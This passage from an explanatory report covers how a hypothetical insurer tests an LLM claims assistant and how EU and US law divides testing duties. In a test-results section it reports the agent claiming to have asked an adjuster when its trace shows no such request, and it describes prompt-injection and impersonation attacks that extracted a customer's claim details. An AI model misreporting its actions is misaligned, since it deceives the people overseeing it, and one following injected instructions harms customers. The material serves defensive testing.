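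Goh and colleagues define a safety score as the share of adversarial prompts that get a safe response, which is one minus the attack success rate. They often treat a refusal as safe and say that usefulness needs a separate test. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured the share of refused requests that it should have answered.

### Test the parts and the whole

IMDA describes two ways to test a component. A tester can run it in isolation, or run the application with and without it and compare the results. The insurer can check the search without calling the model, or switch off the email filter to see how many disclosures it was preventing.

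Goh and colleagues at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, prefer to test the whole application as a black box through a single API, because users see only its inputs and outputs. They tried this on two public-facing chatbots and report that it revealed risks early enough for the developers to fix them before launch, but they do not publish the scores.

Both kinds of test are necessary, because an application can fail even when every part works. Suppose an adjuster has approved £900 for a customer's carpet, and the customer's policy has a £250 excess, so the correct payment is £650. The claims database records the approved amount before the excess is deducted, but the tester who checked the model in isolation assumed that the recorded amount was the amount to pay and wrote the sample records on that basis.

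| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds the excess clause | Pass |
| Claim lookup | Returns the £900 in the record | Pass |
| Model | Requests the sum in a sample record | Pass |
| Payment check | Allows no more than the approved amount or £1,000 | Pass |
| Payment tool | Sends the requested sum to the account on record | Pass |
| Whole assistant | Pays the £650 that the adjuster calculated | Fail: it pays £900 |

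The model could reasonably have assumed that an adjuster had already deducted the excess. The fault is that two parts of the assistant use "approved amount" to mean different things. Testing either part alone would not find this, but testing the whole assistant finds it immediately if an adjuster has independently worked out the correct payment. The insurer can then rename the field or have ordinary code subtract the excess.

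IMDA notes that an application may give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, perhaps because the model could answer without them. At Changi General, the testing firm Softserve therefore added two checks inside the pipeline. One compared the facts the model extracted with those an expert identified. The other applied the medical guideline's decision tree to the extracted facts and compared the result with the application's recommendation. Ordinary code can do both checks, so they also reduced the testers' reliance on a language model as judge.

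### Decide how many runs are enough

Suppose the assistant has a probability $p$ of making a wrongful payment in each run, and that runs are independent. The chance of seeing no wrongful payments in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
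|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After 300 clean runs, the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate of wrongful payments is below about 1%. If the assistant makes 3,000 payments a month, up to about 30 could still be wrongful, which is a good reason to keep caps on payments even after a perfect test.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Sets of that size are good for finding common faults but can't establish that a serious fault is rare. The Starter Kit also repeats an error from the pilot report, that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000:

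$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 92{,}000$$

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Running 300 tasks three times gives 900 runs, but if one task fails once it will probably fail again, so a clean result supports a bound somewhere between 0.33% and 1%. Goh and colleagues tested 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which they made by applying attack templates to the basic set. That is 21 variants per basic prompt. A common rough adjustment for groups of $m$ related cases is

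$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With $m = 21$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, 33,600 prompts contain about as much information as 3,055 independent ones.

The bound also applies only to emails like those in the sample. If the insurer tests with last summer's emails, 300 clean runs are weak evidence of how the assistant will perform in the week after a flood. They are even weaker evidence of how it will handle attackers, who look for inputs that work and send those. If the insurer fixes a fault and reruns the same 300 cases, it can't claim the 1% bound again, because it has fitted the assistant to those cases. It should hold back some cases for the final test.

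### Check an automated judge against people

A program can check whether a payment was £650, but deciding whether a reply is misleading takes judgment. In 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 cases (the report gives both numbers), testers used a language model as a judge, usually with some human review. These model judges can be badly wrong, and the three that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared disagreed widely about fraud.

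The insurer checks its judge by asking two claims handlers to grade the same 200 replies separately, without seeing the judge's grades. If the handlers often disagree, the grading criteria are probably too vague for a model as well. After the handlers clarify the criteria and settle their differences, the insurer compares their grades with the judge's.

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: faulty |
|---|---|---|
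| Handlers: acceptable | 171 | 9 |
| Handlers: faulty | 8 | 12 |

The judge agrees with the handlers on 183 of the 200 replies, or 91.5%. That sounds good, but a judge that approved every reply would agree 90% of the time. This one misses 8 of the 20 faulty replies. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.915 - 0.816}{1 - 0.816} \approx 0.54$$

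A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance.

The insurer can also use the comparison to correct later results. The judge catches 60% of faulty replies ($c$) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones ($a$). If it flags a share $f$ of replies in a new test, the true share of faulty replies is roughly $(f-a)/(c-a)$. If it flags 8%, the estimate is $(0.08-0.05)/(0.60-0.05)$, or 5.5%.

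The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimate of $c$, which here is based on 20 faulty replies. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 36% to 81%. The insurer can easily narrow it by adding replies with known faults, such as a wrong excess or an invented deadline. It should repeat the check when it changes the judge or when the assistant starts making different kinds of mistakes. In the pilot report, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own tests.

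### Set pass marks, read the traces and decide

The insurer sets its pass marks before it sees any results, because people who want to launch a product can usually find a reason to accept the score it got. Only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion, so the insurer will have to set most of its pass marks itself.

IMDA recommends absolute limits for severe or irreversible harms. For other harms, it recommends comparisons, such as requiring an application to do at least as well as staff, its previous version or similar products. GovTech's testing service, Litmus, requires 95% safe responses by default, on the grounds that most users of government chatbots won't try sophisticated attacks. It still investigates every failure that could do serious harm. A 95% pass mark would be far too low for payments, because it would let the assistant pay the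 wrong person once in 20 runs.

Having fixed the excess, the insurer runs 300 fresh tasks three times each, and makes 200 attack attempts.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments | None | 2 of 900 runs |
| Successful attacks | None | 3 of 200 attempts |
| Task success | 93%, the claims handlers' rate on the same emails | 94% |
| Success on all three runs | 85% | 88% |
| Supported claims | 98% | 98.6% |

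The insurer now reads the trace of every failure and of a random sample of successes. Both wrongful payments came from one task, in which the customer had two open claims and the lookup tool searched by surname and returned the older one. In the three successful attacks, the sender pretended to be a customer's son and received details of her claim. Among the sampled successes, the insurer finds several cases where the agent wrote "I have asked an adjuster to look at this" but the trace contains no such request. Singapore AISI recommends checking whether an agent did what it says it did.

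Traces can also reveal a faulty test. IMDA notes that an application may score badly because the judge made mistakes. In four of the pilot's cases, the testers could not see enough of what happened between steps. The insurer should therefore make sure its logs are complete before it starts testing.

The assistant did better than the claims handlers on the averages but failed both absolute limits. Instead of cancelling the launch, the insurer could make the lookup tool require a claim number, ask customers to log in before they discuss a claim, and launch without the payment tool while it tests the fixes on new cases. Goh and colleagues argue that a poor score need not rule out deployment if measures outside the tested application, such as requiring users to log in, reduce the risk enough.

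IMDA allows deployers to adjust pass marks after testing if they have evidence and document the reasons. This is sensible when another safeguard has made a failure less serious, but it also lets the product team lower the standard. Someone with no stake in the launch date should approve any change.

### Retest after changes and watch the live system

A pass applies to one configuration. IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change to the model, instructions, architecture or integrations, and running a smaller selection at regular intervals. For the claims assistant, a reasonable plan would be:

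| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model version | All tests |
| Instructions | Tests of the whole assistant, including attacks |
| Policy documents or search index | Retrieval, supported claims, and tasks that involve the changed policies |
| Tool or tool description | Tests of that tool, and tasks that use it, including timeouts |
| Permissions | Wrongful actions and attacks |

Many APIs let a deployer request a fixed version of a model instead of a general name that the developer can redirect to a newer one. This practice, called version pinning, gives the deployer time to test an update before customers encounter it, but only until the developer retires the old version. Pinning may not cover the filters and other software that the developer runs around the model.

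Providers can also make mistakes, as when one served Gringras the wrong version of Gemini. An insurer in the same position would have answered customers with a model it had never tested. It can reduce this risk by recording the version the API reports for each call. It can also run the same 30 or so tasks every night and look for sudden changes in the results, in case the reported version is wrong.

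To compare two versions, the insurer should run both on the same tasks. Suppose it tries a new model on 300 tasks.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 262 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 20 |

Success falls from 92.0% to 88.7%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 300 tasks, a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. But both versions ran the same 300 tasks, so the insurer can use a paired test, which counts only the 18 tasks where their results differ. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The pairing also gives the insurer 14 traces to read, from the tasks that changed from success to failure. Some of these changes will be random, as Encarnación and colleagues found when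 they repeated identical questions, so the insurer should run the 14 tasks several more times before looking for a cause.

After launch, the insurer can review a random sample of traces, but this is a poor way to find rare errors. If 0.5% of runs contain a wrongful payment, a weekly review of 100 traces has only a 39% chance of including one. A program that compares every payment with the claim record is much better at finding errors that code can recognise. For other errors, the insurer can record how often claims handlers overrule the assistant, and turn complaints into new test cases. Singapore AISI suggests using pre-launch tests to decide what should trigger a reassessment. For example, one payment to the wrong person could automatically switch off the payment tool until someone has read the trace.

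### What it costs and where to start

Many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50–100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most used a few hundred test cases. Participants didn't report computing costs consistently, but the costs don't seem to have been significant.

The insurer would have a similar amount of work. If an adjuster needs 15 minutes to prepare each case, 300 cases take 75 hours. Checking the judge takes another 13 hours if two handlers each spend two minutes on each of 200 replies. Reading 54 failed runs at ten minutes each takes nine hours. The total is just under 100 hours, not counting the time needed to build the safe copy. Later rounds take less time because the insurer can reuse most of the cases.

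A small insurance broker may not have 100 hours for testing, but free software can help with general risks. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run IMDA's tests in a tool called Moonshot, which gives the application a grade from A to E. But IMDA says that tests for data leakage depend on which data an application can access, so the broker couldn't tell from an A for data disclosure whether its assistant reveals one client's claim to another.

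The broker would do better to start with its own work. It could list the three outcomes it fears most, remove any tool or permission the assistant doesn't need, and have the assistant draft replies without sending them. Then it could run 50 old emails three times each, add a few attack emails, and read every trace. It doesn't need an automated judge for a test this small. Even if all 50 cases pass, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, so a person should keep checking the drafts. If the broker receives 20 emails a day and records each correction, it will have 300 more test cases after three working weeks.

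## What does the law require of developers and deployers?

An insurer that tested its claims assistant this thoroughly would do so mostly by choice. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for companies that build on other companies' models, but even there the duty to test an application depends on its purpose.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies in part. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's strictest duties. The Act is binding, but the European Commission's guidelines on how to read it are not, and developers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign the accompanying Code of Practice.

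### Roles under the EU AI Act

The Act puts most duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, according to the Act's definition, quoted by VDE, a German engineering association.

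The company that trains the model is a model provider, and the company that builds an application on it is a system provider. An insurer that builds its own claims assistant and uses it is both system provider and deployer. If the insurer buys a finished assistant, the vendor is normally the system provider and the insurer only a deployer, with fewer duties.

Real supply chains don't always fit the Act's roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it, and *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) describes chains as often far more complex and dynamic than those roles. For example, a contractor that connects the assistant to the payment system may be neither provider nor deployer, even though its work affects where payments go.

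### What model developers owe to those who build on their models

Since 2 August 2025, model providers have had to supply information to companies that intend to integrate their models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires this information to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The information must also include at least the items in Annex XII.

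*Annex XII* of the EU AI Act lists the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the size and format of inputs and outputs, the tools and instructions needed for integration, and the data used for training and testing. It doesn't list evaluation results, which developers must record in a separate file that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. An insurer could therefore receive everything in Annex XII but no prompt-injection scores. The insurer could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires test results, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail a good understanding takes. System cards often contain more than the legal minimum.

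Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A deployer that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no legal right to this information.

An insurer that builds on a model and doesn't get the required documents from the model's provider can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which requires the insurer to identify itself and explain the alleged breach. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

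Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of the most capable models to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. These risks come from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. A weakness that let one hidden instruction hijack thousands of companies' applications could plausibly qualify, but a tendency to overpay for purchases would not.

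The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how signatories can meet this duty, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, but signatories recognise that they should consider the system architecture, the other software into which customers may integrate the model, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. They also recognise that it is important to cooperate with downstream companies, which may include agreeing to share information about risks.

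Under Appendix 3.2 of the code, signatories' evaluations should match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the examples. A signatory that expects customers to run its model as an agent therefore shouldn't test it only as a chatbot. But it can satisfy the appendix with a representative scaffold of its own, and the appendix doesn't require it to test with the insurer's payment limits.

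The code also has a commitment on allocating responsibility for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it covers who inside the model provider oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk. The commitment is easy to misread as dividing work between developers and deployers.

### When responsibility passes down the chain

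Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer would meet the last condition if it bought a general office assistant and used it to price life insurance.

The original provider then loses that role for that system but has to help the new provider. Since the July amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. But the original provider doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documents if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore exempt itself by adding one sentence to its terms. If the insurer ignores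 that sentence, it takes on the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair if the insurer knowingly broke the terms, but its customers still end up with a poorly documented system.

The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It isn't clear how this would work for an open-weight model, since most companies that download one accept a standard licence and never deal with the developer.

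Modifying a model can also make a company a model provider, though few deployers will make changes anywhere near large enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that figure is a rule of thumb, and the real test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

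When nobody outside the developer knows the original figure, the fallback is one third of $10^{23}$ operations, or one third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 old emails of about 1,000 tokens each. A common estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

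$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2 \times 10^{19}$$

Even the lower fallback is about 800 times higher. The threshold spares ordinary deployers from writing documentation for a model they barely altered. But it measures the effort put into a modification rather than how much the model's behavior changes, so a small amount of fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals and still fall far below it.

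A company can also become a model's provider without doing any training, if it puts a system containing the model on the EU market when the model's developer has explicitly excluded the EU. The insurer should check the licence for such an exclusion before it downloads a model.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act requires a test of the whole application when the system is high-risk. Article 9 obliges the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds suited to its purpose and defined in advance. This is close to writing test cases and setting pass marks before looking at the results.

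Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to keep logs under their control for at least six months and ensure that input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties do not include testing the system before launch. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

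These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

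The dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. A deployer that switches to a new model every few months may find it hard to argue that its system's design hasn't changed significantly.

### Is the claims assistant high-risk?

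Suppose the insurer also sells household policies in Ireland, so that EU law applies to its assistant there. The assistant is probably not high-risk. EIOPA's *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector* explains that the high-risk category in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Paying a claim for a burst pipe falls outside that category because it concerns household insurance and involves no risk assessment or pricing.

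The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk a system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit, but not one that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid or calculates how much to pay. Both can determine whether a sick or unemployed person gets money on time, so the distinction follows the wording of the EU AI Act's list more closely than the size of the possible harm.

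The answer could change if the assistant took on more tasks. The law firm William Fry's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines says that a whole system is high-risk if one of its functions is. Arthur Cox, another law firm, says the draft applies the same approach to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the insurer wanted the assistant to quote prices for life insurance, it couldn't avoid the rules by giving that job to a second agent behind the same mailbox.

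The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for feedback before a final version. Even final guidelines would not bind a court. Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, though national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

Some duties apply to the assistant whatever its category. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*), and synthetic text has needed a machine-readable mark. An assistant that answers customers' emails should therefore identify itself as AI, and the insurer needs to check how the marking rule applies to the assistant's replies.

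The AI Act's duties to test look like this:

| Party | What it has to test |
|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The model, for systemic risks |
| Provider of another general-purpose model | Nothing specific, though it usually has to document the tests it did |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The whole system before release, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Nothing before launch, but it has to monitor the system in use |
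| Provider or deployer of a system like the claims assistant | Nothing specific |

So the Act does not clearly require anyone to test whether the assistant pays the right amount, retrieves the current policy, behaves the same after a model update, or has permissions that are harmful only in combination.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, where appropriate to the risk. An insurer whose assistant can read every customer's claim probably can't meet that requirement without testing the assistant for prompt injection. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms, requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. Both laws are mainly about security and resilience, and an assistant can be secure and always available but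 still wrongly tell a customer that her policy doesn't cover her floor.

### American rules for developers and deployers

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on their assessments of that risk when they release a new frontier model.

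The California law counts a single incident as "catastrophic" if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar aim. A deployer that calls a frontier model through an API isn't a frontier developer under either law. The laws benefit such a deployer mainly through the documents that developers publish.

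Laws that apply to deployers tend to cover a particular decision or industry. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and other employment decisions, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. In California, health insurers can't rely on AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary, and a licensed clinician must make that decision.

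An American version of the claims assistant would also fall under state insurance law. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in 2023, which many states have since issued to their insurers. The bulletin is guidance, but in it regulators remind insurers that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply to decisions they make or support with AI. Regulators also expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, including testing and checks on outside suppliers. This expectation applies more directly to an ordinary claims assistant than anything in the frontier laws.

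### Guidance that divides the work by role

Voluntary guidance is often more specific about who should test. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure. Developers should test what they release and share their findings with operators. Operators should run their own tests before deployment, with support from developers.

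In the code, "developer" covers more than the model developer. An insurer that adapts a model into a claims assistant is both developer and operator, so it can't satisfy the code by pointing to the model's system card. Because the code is about security, it covers a hijacked payment better than an accidental error about a policy excess.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance and to decide which actions need human approval. It recommends testing whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and calls its tools correctly. It also recommends allocating responsibilities within the organisation and with outside suppliers, though the organisation that deploys the agent remains accountable for it.

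An insurer in either country could ignore this official guidance without breaking a law. But a customer who later sued for negligence could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

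Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of the site against another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

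The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a wrongful action. Even so, blaming the assistant probably wouldn't work for the insurer. Lawyers who spoke to Live Science about rogue agents expected a similar outcome. AI systems aren't legal persons, and criminal liability commonly depends on knowledge and intent, which makes prosecution harder. But Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by claiming that the AI acted on its own.

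Product liability gives injured people in the EU another way to claim compensation, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. A model could be such a component, so the model developer may be liable alongside the company that built the application.

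The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If the claims assistant sends £640 to the wrong person, the customer has to rely on her contract with the insurer or on a negligence claim.

The case of the customer with the electric oxygen machine and wet sockets is harder. If the assistant tells her to wait ten working days and she is hurt, her injury is a kind of harm the directive covers. The insurer might reply that her complaint is about the content of an email, and that the directive excludes mere information from its definition of a product. She could answer that the defect was in the software, which failed to alert a person. No court has had time to settle this.

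Test records would matter in such a dispute. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. An insurer that kept its traces and test results would at least have evidence to disclose.

The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but companies can largely decide between themselves who bears the cost. Under standard API terms, the developer commonly supplies the model "as is", the customer is responsible for checking outputs and for its own application, and the developer's liability is capped at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the insurer spends £2,000 a month on the model, the cap is £24,000. If an attacker used prompt injection to take £100,000, the insurer would bear at least £76,000 of the loss,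 and probably all of it, because it would first have to show that the developer had broken the contract.

Developers can reasonably argue for such caps because they can't see the insurer's payment limits, and a developer that charged £2,000 for access while covering unlimited payments would soon have to charge much more. But the caps also weaken a developer's financial incentive to fix faults that appear only in customers' applications. A large insurer may be able to negotiate for test results, notice of model changes or a higher cap, while a small broker usually has to accept the standard terms.

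The EU's AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These terms wouldn't be written for systems like the claims assistant. The provision lists tools, services, components and processes but not AI models, even though the July amendments added AI models to the rule on written agreements just above it.

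## How should risk assessment be divided?

A contract can settle who pays for a wrongful payment, but someone still has to look for the fault before it costs anyone money. Researchers have proposed assigning this job to whoever can control the risk, whoever knows most about it, or whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Under all three principles, the same company would assess many of the claims assistant's risks. For example, the insurer sets the service account's permissions, knows what they are for and can narrow them in an afternoon, so it should check them. The principles conflict over risks that depend on several companies' work.

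### Control, knowledge and cost

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a regulated firm delegates work to an agent. Regulators normally assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its own activities, but with AI, other companies have much of the knowledge and control. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use the models, and a firm that knows its own use may be unaware of those limitations. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control.

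No single party has both the knowledge and the control needed to deal with hidden instructions in emails. The developer has attacked its own model many times and knows which tricks work. The insurer knows far less about the attacks, but it decides whether the assistant can email a claim file to a stranger. The developer can describe its attacks to thousands of customers but can't take over managing their permissions, so it is usually easier to share the knowledge than to transfer the control.

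What one party knows about a risk often doesn't reach the others. Reed and colleagues suggest three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they don't realise they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when several parts interact. The risk in the carpet claim arose from an interaction, because "approved amount" had two meanings. Nobody knew about the mismatch, so a rule that assigns each risk to whoever knows about it would have left this one unassigned. It makes more sense to assign the risk to whoever could have discovered it most easily, which in this case was the insurer, because it had both the claims database and the policy.

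The cost principle comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work that draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis, places liability with the party that can reduce the expected harm at least cost. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model that tends to overlook exceptions in long contracts. Each could build its own check for £5,000, or £5 million in total, while the developer could retrain the model for £400,000. The developer should fix the problem, even though each company controls its own application and knows its own contracts best. In the carpet claim, the insurer should fix the problem, because it only has to rename a field, whereas the developer would have to study 1,000 databases to find such faults.

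If only the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost is liable, other parties that could also reduce the harm will tend to spend too little on prevention, because they bear none of the loss. This is a reason to leave the insurer with some of the loss even when the developer could have prevented it, and to leave the developer with some even when the insurer could have prevented it.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to how much each party contributes to the risk, what it knows, what it controls and how able it is to prevent harm. The regulated firm would still be primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, but it also supplies AI, so a proposal to give suppliers more responsibility doesn't obviously serve its interests. Under the proposal, the insurer would answer for every payment, and the developer would answer for weaknesses it knew about and could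 have fixed. The four factors can still point to different parties, so the companies also need a way to divide the testing.

### Assessing a component before anyone knows its use

Carmakers have a similar problem, because their suppliers may not know which car a part will go into. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, includes the "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse independently of its use. The supplier documents an assumed use and tests the component for it. The carmaker then compares the assumed use with the real car. If they don't match, the carmaker has to change the design or get new evidence.

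*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) likens this kind of analysis to the evaluations that developers run on general-purpose models. It calls safety work on the general model "upstream" and safety work on a product in its setting "downstream". The setting can change which safeguards matter. A humanoid robot in a care home needs to limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to disable the robot before they start work.

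A system card can do the supplier's part of this job if it states the conditions behind each result. The insurer then has to check those conditions, or assumptions of use, against its own configuration. Several of the results for GPT-6 Astra have assumptions that the insurer could check:

| Assumption of use | Does the claims assistant meet it? | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions include OpenAI's confirmation policy | No, the insurer writes its own instructions | Write an equivalent policy, or look at the results without one |
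| The user can approve an action when the model asks | No, a customer can't authorise her own payment | Send the request to a claims handler, and test that route |
| The instructions explicitly rule out certain actions | Yes | Keep the wording, and retest if it changes |
| The model version is the one OpenAI tested | Yes, until the next update | Record the version, and retest after an update |

McDermid and colleagues have reservations about assessing components this way. In their experience, a component's possible uses vary so much that it is difficult to analyse them all. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or just one or two driving the rear wheels. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design.

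Ten yes-or-no choices about an application, such as whether the assistant can send email, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible configurations. Differences in the written instructions add more, so no developer could test them all. No one can therefore claim that a model is safe for every use, but a developer can still test a few common uses, describe them precisely and leave the deployer to assess other uses.

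Unstated assumptions are harder to deal with. In Gringras's map-reduce tests, safety scores fell partly because the workers never saw the answer options. A developer probably wouldn't have thought to list "every worker sees the options" as an assumption. If the insurer meets every listed assumption, it has good reason to expect similar results, but it still needs to test the whole assistant.

Developers can also reduce how many uses they have to consider by leaving a safety margin. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses requiring developers to include such "buffers" for the changes customers are likely to make. If a model can't plan a dangerous attack with the best available tools, a weaker scaffold is unlikely to make it succeed. The margin would have to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving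 a finished model raised benchmark performance as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many raised it as much as a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A buffer is much less useful for reliability, because the hardest conditions for one model may be easier for another. In Das and colleagues' legal tests, switching the search method made GPT-5 less accurate and GPT-4 more accurate. A developer therefore can't test its model with one "worst" search method and assume it will do better with the others.

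### Passing down failures instead of scores

McDermid and colleagues want upstream testers to tell deployers how a model can go wrong, as well as how often. They propose adapting HAZOP, a method engineers use to study hazards in industrial plants. Engineers take something that flows through the plant and use guidewords to ask how it might deviate from the design. The claims assistant's payments can be analysed in the same way.

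| Guideword | What could happen | What the insurer could ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
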